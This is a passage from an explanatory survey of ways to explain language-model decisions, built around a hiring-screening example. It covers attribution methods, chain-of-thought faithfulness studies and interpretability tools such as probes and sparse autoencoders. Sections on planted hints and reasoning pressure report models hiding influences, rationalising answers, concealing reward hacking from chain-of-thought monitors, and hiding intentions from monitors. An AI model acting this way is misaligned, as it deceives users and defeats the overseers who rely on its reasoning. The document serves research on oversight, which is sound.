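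CAGE removes negative scores, which is a loss in the payroll case, where a certificate might count against "reject". *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs. It runs the model on the original prompt and on one with the selected tokens masked, while the reasoning and answer stay the same. It then works backward through the network, dividing the difference in log-probability at each operation. Where two quantities change together, it splits the joint effect equally. Applied to the two sentences above, that rule would split the overlap of −0.6 into −0.3 each and again give 0.7 and 0.5. The scores add up to the whole measured difference, and the procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

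On 1,243 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace scored best on one deletion measure in 10 of 13 tasks and on another in 11. It also recovered more of the relevant text than FlashTrace, an earlier method for long answers, in every retrieval task. The margin was 6 to 24 percentage points when the task was to find facts planted among distractors. DeltaTrace did less well when a question asked for several items at once. With eight items, its top-scoring 10% of tokens contained only 13.6% of the relevant text, and FlashTrace did better on both deletion measures.

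*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that outsiders can use with access only to a model's probabilities. It deletes each prompt sentence and each reasoning step in turn, and measures the effect on every later step. With 30 prompt sentences and 50 steps, this takes about 80 passes and gives a full map of which steps depended on which. Across four reasoning models and five datasets, AttriCoT beat the closest earlier method, Thought Anchors, in all but one case. On school mathematics problems with one 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 231, against 196 for Thought Anchors and 107 for asking the model to rank the steps. The scoring also works by deleting steps and measuring log-probabilities, so it favours methods built that way.

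Wei and colleagues also found that successive steps depended less and less on the prompt at first, then more again in the middle to late part of the reasoning. They tentatively suggest that the models were checking a candidate answer against the question.

DeltaTrace and AttriCoT both hold the written reasoning fixed, apart from any step they delete. They can therefore measure how much the gap sentence supported this particular chain of thought, but not whether the model would have reached "reject" through different reasoning without it. Testing that requires generating the reasoning again many times without the sentence, which takes much more compute.

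Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, applied integrated gradients to long chains of thought and found that only a small fraction of the text contributed meaningfully to the answer. They used the attribution scores to choose which segments a model should learn from, which improved its accuracy and efficiency. This is indirect evidence that the scores identified useful segments.

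The problem gets worse in long conversations between a user, a model and its software tools. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an output to an earlier turn, then that turn to the ones before it, and so on. On TauBench, a benchmark of such conversations, this raised the share of true source turns recovered from 18% to 87%, averaged over several models and two scoring methods. Single-step attribution tended to stop at an intermediate message that only passed the information on.

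### When the model returns only text

Without access to the model's probabilities, one can delete a sentence from the prompt, generate new answers and compare their meaning with the original, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues did. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate network, called a surrogate, on many of the model's prompts and responses to distinguish genuine pairs from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to pick the few prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the output. After training, the method needs no further queries to the model.

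Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal. In hiring, for example, if the model writes that an applicant lacks payroll software experience, a network trained on matching could easily pick the CV's sentence about software because it is on the same topic. The gap in the CV may still have caused the rejection. To find out, the employer would have to edit the CV and run the model again.

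### What the model already knew

Suppose the job advertisement says that payroll clerks must keep salaries confidential. The model probably assumes this anyway, so deleting the sentence barely changes the output and the sentence's score is near zero. A reader can't tell from the score whether the sentence was irrelevant or redundant.

Trinh and colleagues tested whether attribution methods can distinguish passages a model already knows from new ones. They trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then asked them questions accompanied by six passages, three from that collection and three from another not used in this training. They adapted four methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, to label each passage as known or new. The best method labeled 52% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The extra training also changed which passages ranked highest.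 Agreement between the rankings before and after it was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

None of these methods was designed to produce such labels, and the models may have met some of the supposedly new material in their original training. Still, deleting a sentence from the prompt doesn't delete the same knowledge from the weights, so a low score is poor evidence that the model didn't use the fact.

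### Heat maps for pictures

When the input is a picture, the parts are usually pixels or small patches, and software displays their scores as a heat map. All the methods above have visual versions. However, of the 122 studies collected in *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025), only 20 were about post hoc methods, while 76 were about models with interpretable components built in.

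Reasoning in words about an image raises the same problem as any other chain of thought. If a model reads a scanned payroll certificate, writes down the grade and then answers from what it wrote, a map of direct influence on the answer may miss the certificate. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) therefore treats image patches, prompt words and generated words as one sequence and traces influence from the answer through the generated words back to the image.

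For image generators, the map is usually of the generated image rather than the prompt. Many generators use attention to connect words in the prompt with regions of the image, so averaging the attention weights for "desk" shows where that word had the most attention. The dispute about attention applies here too. A user can check the map by changing the word, keeping the starting noise the same, and seeing which region changes.

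### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that have two desirable properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score its function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

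Someone might use such scores to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near an input, for example that raising a feature would raise the output or that it would lower it. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any moderately flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks, every rule for reading the scores satisfies:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Both refer to the least favourable model in the class. Random guessing does equally well.

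A hypothetical screening model uses one feature, years of experience, and predicts a 0.3 chance of an interview at zero years and 0.6 at eight. With zero years as the baseline, completeness requires the feature's score to be +0.3 for an applicant with eight years. That score depends only on the predictions at zero and eight years, so it would be the same even if the model penalized overqualified people and a ninth year lowered the applicant's chances.

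A similar problem can arise with the two CV sentences. If, in a different model, A alone were worth 1.4, B alone 1.2, and both together 1.2, the Shapley values would still be 0.7 and 0.5, but deleting A would have no effect.

The theorem covers the worst case, and the methods might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with trained networks on eight tabular and image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to a feature. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The networks were much smaller than today's language models and took numerical features as input instead of sentences.

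Complete and linear scores are still a valid way to divide up a total difference, and they are reliable for linear models. But without further assumptions about the model, we cannot use such a score alone to infer what some other change to the input would do. The theorem does not cover leave-one-out, which measures a deletion directly, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. To find out what some other change would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and querying the model repeatedly. The rejected applicant would need to do this anyway to learn whether a payroll certificate would have helped, because attribution can score only what is in the prompt, and her CV doesn't mention one.

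## Asking the model for its reasons

The employer could skip these calculations and ask the model why it rejected the applicant. This requires only text access and costs almost nothing. The reply comes in sentences a hiring manager can read and can mention the missing payroll certificate, but it is hard to find out whether the reply is true.

### Reasons written after the answer and before it

The model's sentence about payroll software came too late to cause the verdict, but it could still be accurate. The CV is still in the prompt when the network writes the reason, so whatever raised the probability of "reject" may shape the reason too. But the stated reason doesn't have to match what caused the verdict. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. Inside the network they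 found a different method, including features that worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain is part of the input when the model produces its verdict. If the chain includes "fourteen months out of work, skills may be out of date", the network can use those words when it computes the probability of "reject", and different words might have led to a different verdict.

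But the CV is part of the input as well, and the network can draw on it directly. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe this as two routes from the prompt $P$ to the answer $A$, one through the chain $C$ and one that bypasses it. They ask three things of a faithful chain. It should be sufficient, meaning that someone who reads only the chain has little uncertainty left about the answer (the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low). It should be complete, meaning that the prompt adds almost nothing once the reader has the chain:

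$$I(P;A\mid C)\approx 0$$

And it should be necessary, meaning that changing the chain changes the answer.

A chain can meet one requirement and fail another. Suppose it lists several weaknesses in the application and concludes that the candidate is a poor fit. Anyone could predict "reject" from that, so the chain is sufficient. But if the model also relied on the name of her college and the chain leaves it out, the chain is incomplete, because a reader who knew how the model treats that college could predict the verdict better by also looking at the CV. Even a sensible chain is unnecessary if the model would have written "reject" after any chain.

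### Planting a hint

Nobody has a full list of what influenced a verdict, so it is hard to check a chain of thought for omissions. Researchers get around this by adding a known influence. An auditor could take an application that the model marks "interview", add the line "The head of payroll thinks this one is a reject", and run the model again. If the answer is still "interview", the auditor discards the case because there is no influence to report. If it changes to "reject", the added line presumably made the difference, and the auditor checks whether the chain mentions the head of payroll.

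When the model samples its output, its verdict might have changed even without the hint, so many researchers have the model always pick the most likely token. They also tend to use multiple-choice exam questions, because software can easily check the answer and the hint can point to a particular wrong option.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. One cue was to reorder the options in the prompt so that the right one was always in the same position. The models often picked that position on the next question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains contained detailed arguments for whichever option the model had picked, but no mention of the ordering. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tested how much the answer depended on the chain by cutting chains short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing them. The results varied a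 lot between tasks. In one case they deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", and the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144.

Those models are long obsolete and were not trained to reason at length. In 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the hint test on two reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs) to write long chains of thought. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, a tag in the question's metadata, and information that the model should not have had. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't seem to have been the reason.

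### What twelve open-weight models wrote

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 exam questions, using the same six kinds of hint. Among the roughly 10,000 cases where a hint swayed the answer, the share of chains that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The low figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 therefore do not hold for reasoning models in general. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and chains acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

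Many products show the user only the final answer and hide the reasoning. In a second paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the hinted wrong option:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

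Someone who saw only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best record in the first paper for being open in its reasoning, but in 92.5% of its cases here the hint appeared in the reasoning and not in the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B had the smallest gap between reasoning and answer, at 19.6%.

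The 55.4% is a rough figure. Young's keywords include "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily appear by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning, but less easily in a short answer. The 10,506 cases may also include questions that the model would have got wrong in the same way without a hint. Mentioning a hint is also different from admitting that it had an effect. When the hint was a professor's opinion, words such as "professor" or "expert" appeared in the reasoning or the answer in nearly 98% of cases. But in the first paper, where language models judged the chains, only 53.9% counted as acknowledging that kind of hint. A model can mention the professor's view in its chain and then present the same choice as its own conclusion, although Young cautions that the two methods of measurement might explain the difference.

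Young suggests that models recognize the influence internally and suppress it in their answers. Another explanation fits the table about as well. Answers are short summaries, and nobody asked these models to list their influences. In either case, the rejected applicant sees only the short summary, which may omit the influence.

These tests probably also miss some of what matters in hiring. Most of the hints planted in them are misleading, but a shortcut such as a college name usually persists because it often gives the right answer. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, as Young notes. If that pattern holds elsewhere, chains will be least informative about the cues that usually lead to the right answer.

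### Asking again, or asking harder

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested whether better questions help. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, mentioned a planted hint unprompted in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. This rate includes trials where the hint had no effect, so it isn't comparable with the figures above. Asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, the models said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them. But the question containing the hint was still in the conversation during the follow-up, so a model could have found the hint then, and a "yes" shows little about what happened during the first answer.

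Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they reported hints (21.8%). Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points in a follow-up experiment. In 220 trials with no hint, 68.2% of responses under the same instruction were counted as reporting one. Mehta's software looked for words such as "hint" and "notice", so it may have counted "I notice no hints" as a report of a hint. That would inflate both the 68.2% and the 100%. An employer who adds "list everything that influenced you" to the screening prompt will get longer lists but will still need another way to check them.

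### Why a chain of thought may not be an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not sufficient as an explanation unless someone verifies it by other means. They set out four criteria for a faithful chain:

1. Causal relevance: each step matters. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
2. Causal dependence: the conclusion really rests on the reasoning, and the model did not reach it for other reasons and justify it afterwards.
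3. Completeness: the chain gives all the causally important factors, though it need not describe every computation.
4. Soundness: the steps meet normal standards of reasoning, such as logic or the relevant law.

The fourth criterion, soundness, can conflict with the others, because a faithful account of bad reasoning will be unsound. Barez and colleagues say all four are necessary, but concede that soundness isn't a strict requirement.

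The planted-hint results mostly concern dependence and completeness. In one case from Lindsey and colleagues, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but internal tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found other failures that occurred without a hint. Some chains contained an error but later used the correct value without mentioning the change. For example, a chain might give a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then use the correct value, 13, to calculate the perimeter. A reader who followed the written steps would not arrive at the model's answer. On difficult competition problems, they also found chains that made nonsensical leaps but ended in the right solution.

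Barez and colleagues expect such failures to persist because a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, computes many things in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of text. To find the square root of 144, the network might recall the answer, run something like a calculation and match the question to similar ones, all at once. The chain describes one of these routes, and deleting that description may not change the answer because the others still work. This account is plausible, but they acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models.

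They also estimated how many researchers treat chains as explanations. GPT-4o classified the 1,000 most recent papers up to June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought. It labeled 21.7% as depending on the chain being a true account of the model's computation, either in their methods (18.6%) or in an argument about safety or deployment (3.1%). The share was 14 of 35 in medicine and 3 of 13 in law and finance, which are small samples. Some of the papers in the 21.7% may have relied on faithful chains, so the figure is the share whose methods or arguments would be undermined if their chains were unfaithful.

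Barez and colleagues give three reasons to treat a model's explanation differently from a person's, even though people rationalize too and nobody expects recruiters to have their brains scanned. First, investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas users often accept a chain of thought without checking it. Second, training can push a model to keep its real objectives out of its text. Third, researchers are allowed to look inside a model in ways they are not allowed to look inside a person.

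### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to inferring from hint tests that a chain of thought is unfaithful. They argue that any readable account of a huge parallel computation has to leave things out, so a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. When they ran the usual test on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, it labelled at least 80% of chains unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to the same chains.

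In the first, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and took a changed answer as evidence that the chain had mattered. The answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful chains in many settings, and for 60% in one. In the second, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that mattered. But both tests measure whether the reasoning affected the answer, and a rationalization can affect it too. If the head of payroll's opinion leads the model to write three paragraphs about the applicant's weaknesses, and those paragraphs lead to "reject", the chain passes the three-dots test while concealing the opinion's influence. Zaman and Srivastava report that hints can act through chains that never name them. This is evidence that such chains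 can affect the answer, but a reader still couldn't tell from them whether the head of payroll's opinion played a part.

Their other argument is that more samples bring the hint to light. They generated 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains mentions the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of chains that ended in the hinted answer, and $c$ is the number of those that mention the hint. For hints citing a Stanford professor, gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 at $k=16$, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples barely helped for hints in metadata or visual marks.

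A score of 0.9 can occur even if individual chains nearly always omit the hint. If each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 chains would still give about a 0.89 chance of at least one mention. An ordinary user reads only one chain. The result also suggests an easy check for auditors, who can sample many chains for the same CV and look for reasons that appear only occasionally. They can then test each of those reasons by editing the CV.

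An incomplete explanation isn't necessarily false, which weakens any claim that hint tests measure the share of chains of thought that are lies. The distinction matters less to the payroll applicant, because she can't contest a deciding factor that the explanation leaves out, whether or not the rest is true. That factor could be her race or sex.

### When the model needs its written reasoning

A stronger reply to Barez and colleagues, which they discuss themselves, is that on hard enough problems the model cannot reach the answer without writing out the steps, so the chain is part of the computation that produces the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by taking chains that led to correct answers, corrupting one step, cutting off everything after it and making the model continue. The written step probably controlled the outcome if the error carries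 through, and did not if the model still gets the right answer.

Errors planted in Gemma-2-9B's reasoning chain led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge exams and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on these was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so the chain affected its answers more on tasks where it was less accurate. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. In a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, planted errors led to wrong answers less often overall, and the rates differed less between tasks.

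The three headline figures mix difficulty with the kind of error, because only the school mathematics problems had wrong numbers planted in them. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations. Wrong numbers carried through in 64.5% of cases on multi-step arithmetic from the hard set, 16 times the rate on school problems. Misleading sentences carried through in only 6.5% of cases on school problems. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the explained variation to difficulty, but the kind of error evidently mattered too, since misleading sentences carried through in at most about 24% of cases on the same multi-step arithmetic.

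A question can also be difficult because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Among the exam subjects, planted errors carried through to the answer most often on "global facts" (53.7%) and least often on high-school psychology (7.5%). Questions about global facts rarely need a long derivation, so the model may have followed the planted statement because it didn't know the answer, rather than because it needed the chain to work it out.

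There is some evidence from much larger models. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the blogger thezvi of Google's safety documents for that model, reports that Argon can often hide its intentions from a monitor reading its chain of thought, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. We would expect this if Argon relies on the text to solve those tasks. But Pfau and colleagues found that models could solve some problems better after writing meaningless filler such as dots, so part of the benefit of a chain may come from the extra computation and not from the meaning of the words.

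Screening a CV for a payroll job looks like an easy task in this sense. A model can presumably reach "reject" in one pass, without needing to write down intermediate results. If so, its chain of thought is less likely to affect the answer here than in a long proof, and the employer has less reason to trust it as an explanation.

### Training models to report what influenced them

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to write more informative chains of thought. They add a cue to a question and run the model with and without it. A second language model, the simulator, receives the question with the cue, the chain and the answer, and predicts what the first model answered without the cue. The chain counts as faithful if this prediction is right. For example, if the cue is a professor's suggested answer and the chain includes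 "I am going with the professor", the simulator can infer that the answer would have been different without the cue. If the model would in fact have given the same answer anyway, the simulator will probably predict wrongly, and the chain will then count as unfaithful.

When a chain fails, the model rewrites it to state the influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the good chains more likely and the bad ones less likely. Rewriting was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. The model can still defer to professors, because the method rewards only an accurate report of whether it did.

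Hase and Potts score the result with the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{TPR}\times(1-\text{FPR})}$$

TPR is the share of influenced answers that the simulator catches, and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. A hypothetical simulator with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% would score 85 out of 100. Training raised the score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. Describing the test to the model or telling it to reason for longer helped less. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, but they improved more with training.

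The gains were much smaller beyond planted cues. The simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points when the question was edited in a more general way, such as by swapping "most" for "least". The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argue against an option instead of for one. It seems much more likely that the model learned to report a particular kind of influence than that its chains became faithful in general. A screening model's explanations might, after this training, reliably mention the head of payroll's opinion but still omit the career gap. Some researchers train models to predict their own behaviour more directly.

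Jia and colleagues change how the model learns from the reward, not the reward itself. In one version, the training software blocks the learning signal that runs straight from the answer to the prompt, so weight updates cannot directly strengthen the route that bypasses the chain. They tried their methods on models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. One task was repairing faulty code, where a model could cheat by writing a table of the outputs needed to pass the visible tests. After this training, the chains revealed such cheating more often. In some settings, the models also became less susceptible to wrong hints.

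### What happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less honest. Google estimated the effect by analysing an existing run that had put direct pressure on the reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly) became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

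This was a small run, separate from any production model, and nearly two thirds of the hacks were still visible in the reasoning at the end. In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning (presumably from whatever scored the outputs), mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. Baker and colleagues saw something similar in 2025 when they based part of the reward on a monitor's reading of the chain of thought. Their models learned to write harmless-looking chains while continuing to misbehave.

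The pressure can also be indirect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with openly available models that learned to hack their rewards. When training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original outputs, the models hacked while their chains described honest attempts to solve the problem. Perhaps the penalty discouraged talk of cheating because the original model rarely produced it, while the cheating itself earned enough reward to persist despite the penalty.

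Google says it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, and it urges other developers to do the same. The advice applies to employers too. If an employer adapted a screening model by penalizing any mention of career gaps in its reasoning, the gaps could disappear from the reasoning while the model still rejected people for having them.

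## Reading the model's internal representations

Someone who has the model's weights can examine the activations inside the network instead of relying on what the model writes. Whatever made "reject" likely must have passed through those activations. A probe can show that they contain a piece of information, such as the applicant's fourteen-month gap. An intervention can show that the model uses that information, and an attribution graph is meant to show how the model combines it with other information.

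### Is the information there?

Suppose the auditor runs the model on 1,000 CVs, half of them with a career gap, and saves one activation from each. A linear probe learns to tell the two halves apart:

$$\hat p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

$h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize the average of

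$$-\,y\log\hat p-(1-y)\log(1-\hat p)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a CV with a gap and 0 for one without. The finished $w$ is a direction, and the further an activation points along it, the surer the probe is that the CV has a gap. An even simpler method, difference in means, takes the average activation for CVs with a gap, subtracts the average for CVs without one, and uses the result as the direction.

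Both methods detect concepts very well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 500 concepts in two small Gemma 2 models. It scored each method by AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a text containing the concept above one that doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Linear probes scored 0.940 and difference in means 0.942. But a classifier that only counted the words in the text, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. If a CV states that the applicant was out of work, we would expect the activations to contain that. A probe is more useful for something the CV leaves out, such as whether the activations encode an estimate of the applicant's age.

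### Splitting an activation into features

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Reading the network's individual neurons doesn't solve this, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, apparently because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands:

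$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of $f$ measures how active one feature is, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalizes errors in the copy of the activation, and the second penalizes every active feature. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. The second term is the L1 penalty, which was standard when Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a variant in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The L1 penalty also shrinks the features that remain, because it increases with their size as well as their number.

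In an invented example, the activation at the end of the gap sentence might be the sum of 4.1 times an "unemployment" feature, 2.3 times a "dates on a CV" feature, 0.8 times an "apology" feature, and a remainder that the autoencoder did not capture.

Training doesn't name the features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the usual way to name them, which is to collect passages that activate a feature strongly, weakly or not at all, and ask a language model to describe what distinguishes the three groups. The language model then uses its description to estimate how strongly new passages activate the feature. The feature's score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the actual activations.

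A good score shows that the name predicts which text activates the feature, but not how the feature affects the output. Averaging scores over a whole dictionary can also make the dictionary look better than it is, because a feature that is active all the time and makes no sense counts no more than one that is active once in a million words. Smith and colleagues therefore weight each score by how often the feature is active. Automatic names also tend to be shallow. Wu and colleagues found that the ones they used were biased towards particular words and left out more abstract ideas.

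Nobody knows the true list of concepts inside a real model, so we can't check how much of it an autoencoder finds. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations with a known list of concepts, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of it. Real activations may be easier or harder than artificial ones, but the auditor's failure to find a feature for "career gap" is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

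### Does the model use it?

To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, one has to change it and watch the output. Ablation removes a direction from the activation. If $w$ has length 1, the edited activation is

$$h'=h-(h\cdot w)\,w$$

Steering adds a direction $w$ to an activation $h$, giving $h'=h+\alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

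In the earlier invented example, the probability of "interview" was 0.41 for the CV with the gap and 0.70 for the CV without it. The auditor could run the model on the CV without the gap, save the activation of the last token at some middle layer, and paste it into the run on the CV with the gap. If the probability of "interview" then rises to 0.62 (also invented), the patch recovers 0.21 of the 0.29 difference, or 72%. Most of the gap's effect therefore passes through that point in the network. But a whole activation also carries other information, so the auditor would have to patch smaller pieces of it to find out what the model represents there.

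*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives a clear example of intervening on labelled features. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed a group of features they had labelled "Texas" and activated a "California" group they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, although Lindsey and colleagues think it also uses a memorized shortcut.

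A direction that detects a concept may not be useful for changing the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues also used each method to steer models towards a concept while the models followed an unrelated instruction. A language model graded the results from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. Linear probes were among the best detectors but scored 0.098 on steering, worse than nearly every other method, while difference in means scored 0.239. A probe probably uses anything that separates the two sets of texts, including patterns that accompany the concept but have little effect in the network. So if the auditor removes the probe's "career gap" direction and the verdict stays the same, the model may still be using the gap in a form that the probe didn't capture.

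Strong interventions also damage the model. For every steering method in *AxBench*, increasing the strength made the model worse at following instructions. If a strong edit changes the model's decision, that may only show that the model has stopped working properly.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both halves of *AxBench*. Wu and colleagues took the feature whose automatic name matched each concept and got these results:

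| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Smith and colleagues reported a similarly disappointing result in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including disguised ones, and expected a handful of meaningful features to work better than a probe that could use any pattern. A linear probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999 even on kinds of prompt it hadn't trained on. The best single feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data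 closed only about half the gap for single features and small combinations. The team set aside basic research on sparse autoencoders for the time being, and guessed that the field had overinvested in them.

One reply is that the features are sound but badly named. The table partly supports this, since choosing features with labelled examples raises detection from 0.695 to 0.917, and Wu and colleagues blame the automatic names for some of the poor results. But choosing features this way doesn't improve steering in their benchmark. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to name the features as well as choose them. Their sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small number of extra weights. That is an improvement, but LoRA scored 0.615 in the original benchmark, well below the 0.894 for prompting. Needing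 labelled examples of each concept also removes much of the advantage sparse autoencoders have over probes.

The better defence, to my mind the one that survives, is that sparse autoencoders are for finding things that nobody was looking for.

Smith and colleagues found one such use. In an early version of their data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. A probe would have learned this shortcut without anyone noticing. An employer might find a feature for a local college in the same way. Simpler methods can also find such shortcuts, for example reading the texts on which a probe is most confident. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists several other successes, including one where features helped to remove bias from a classifier, but notes that each of the papers reporting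 them studied a single example.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

An attribution graph is meant to show how a model computes one output token from the prompt. Anthropic's researchers set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in the paper by Lindsey and colleagues. They first train a replacement model, in which 30 million sparse features replace the neurons that process each token. For a given prompt, they add error terms for whatever the features miss and copy the original model's attention patterns, which the method does not explain. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, discard those that contribute little, and group the rest by hand under labels such as "Texas". The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by suppressing or swapping features in that model.

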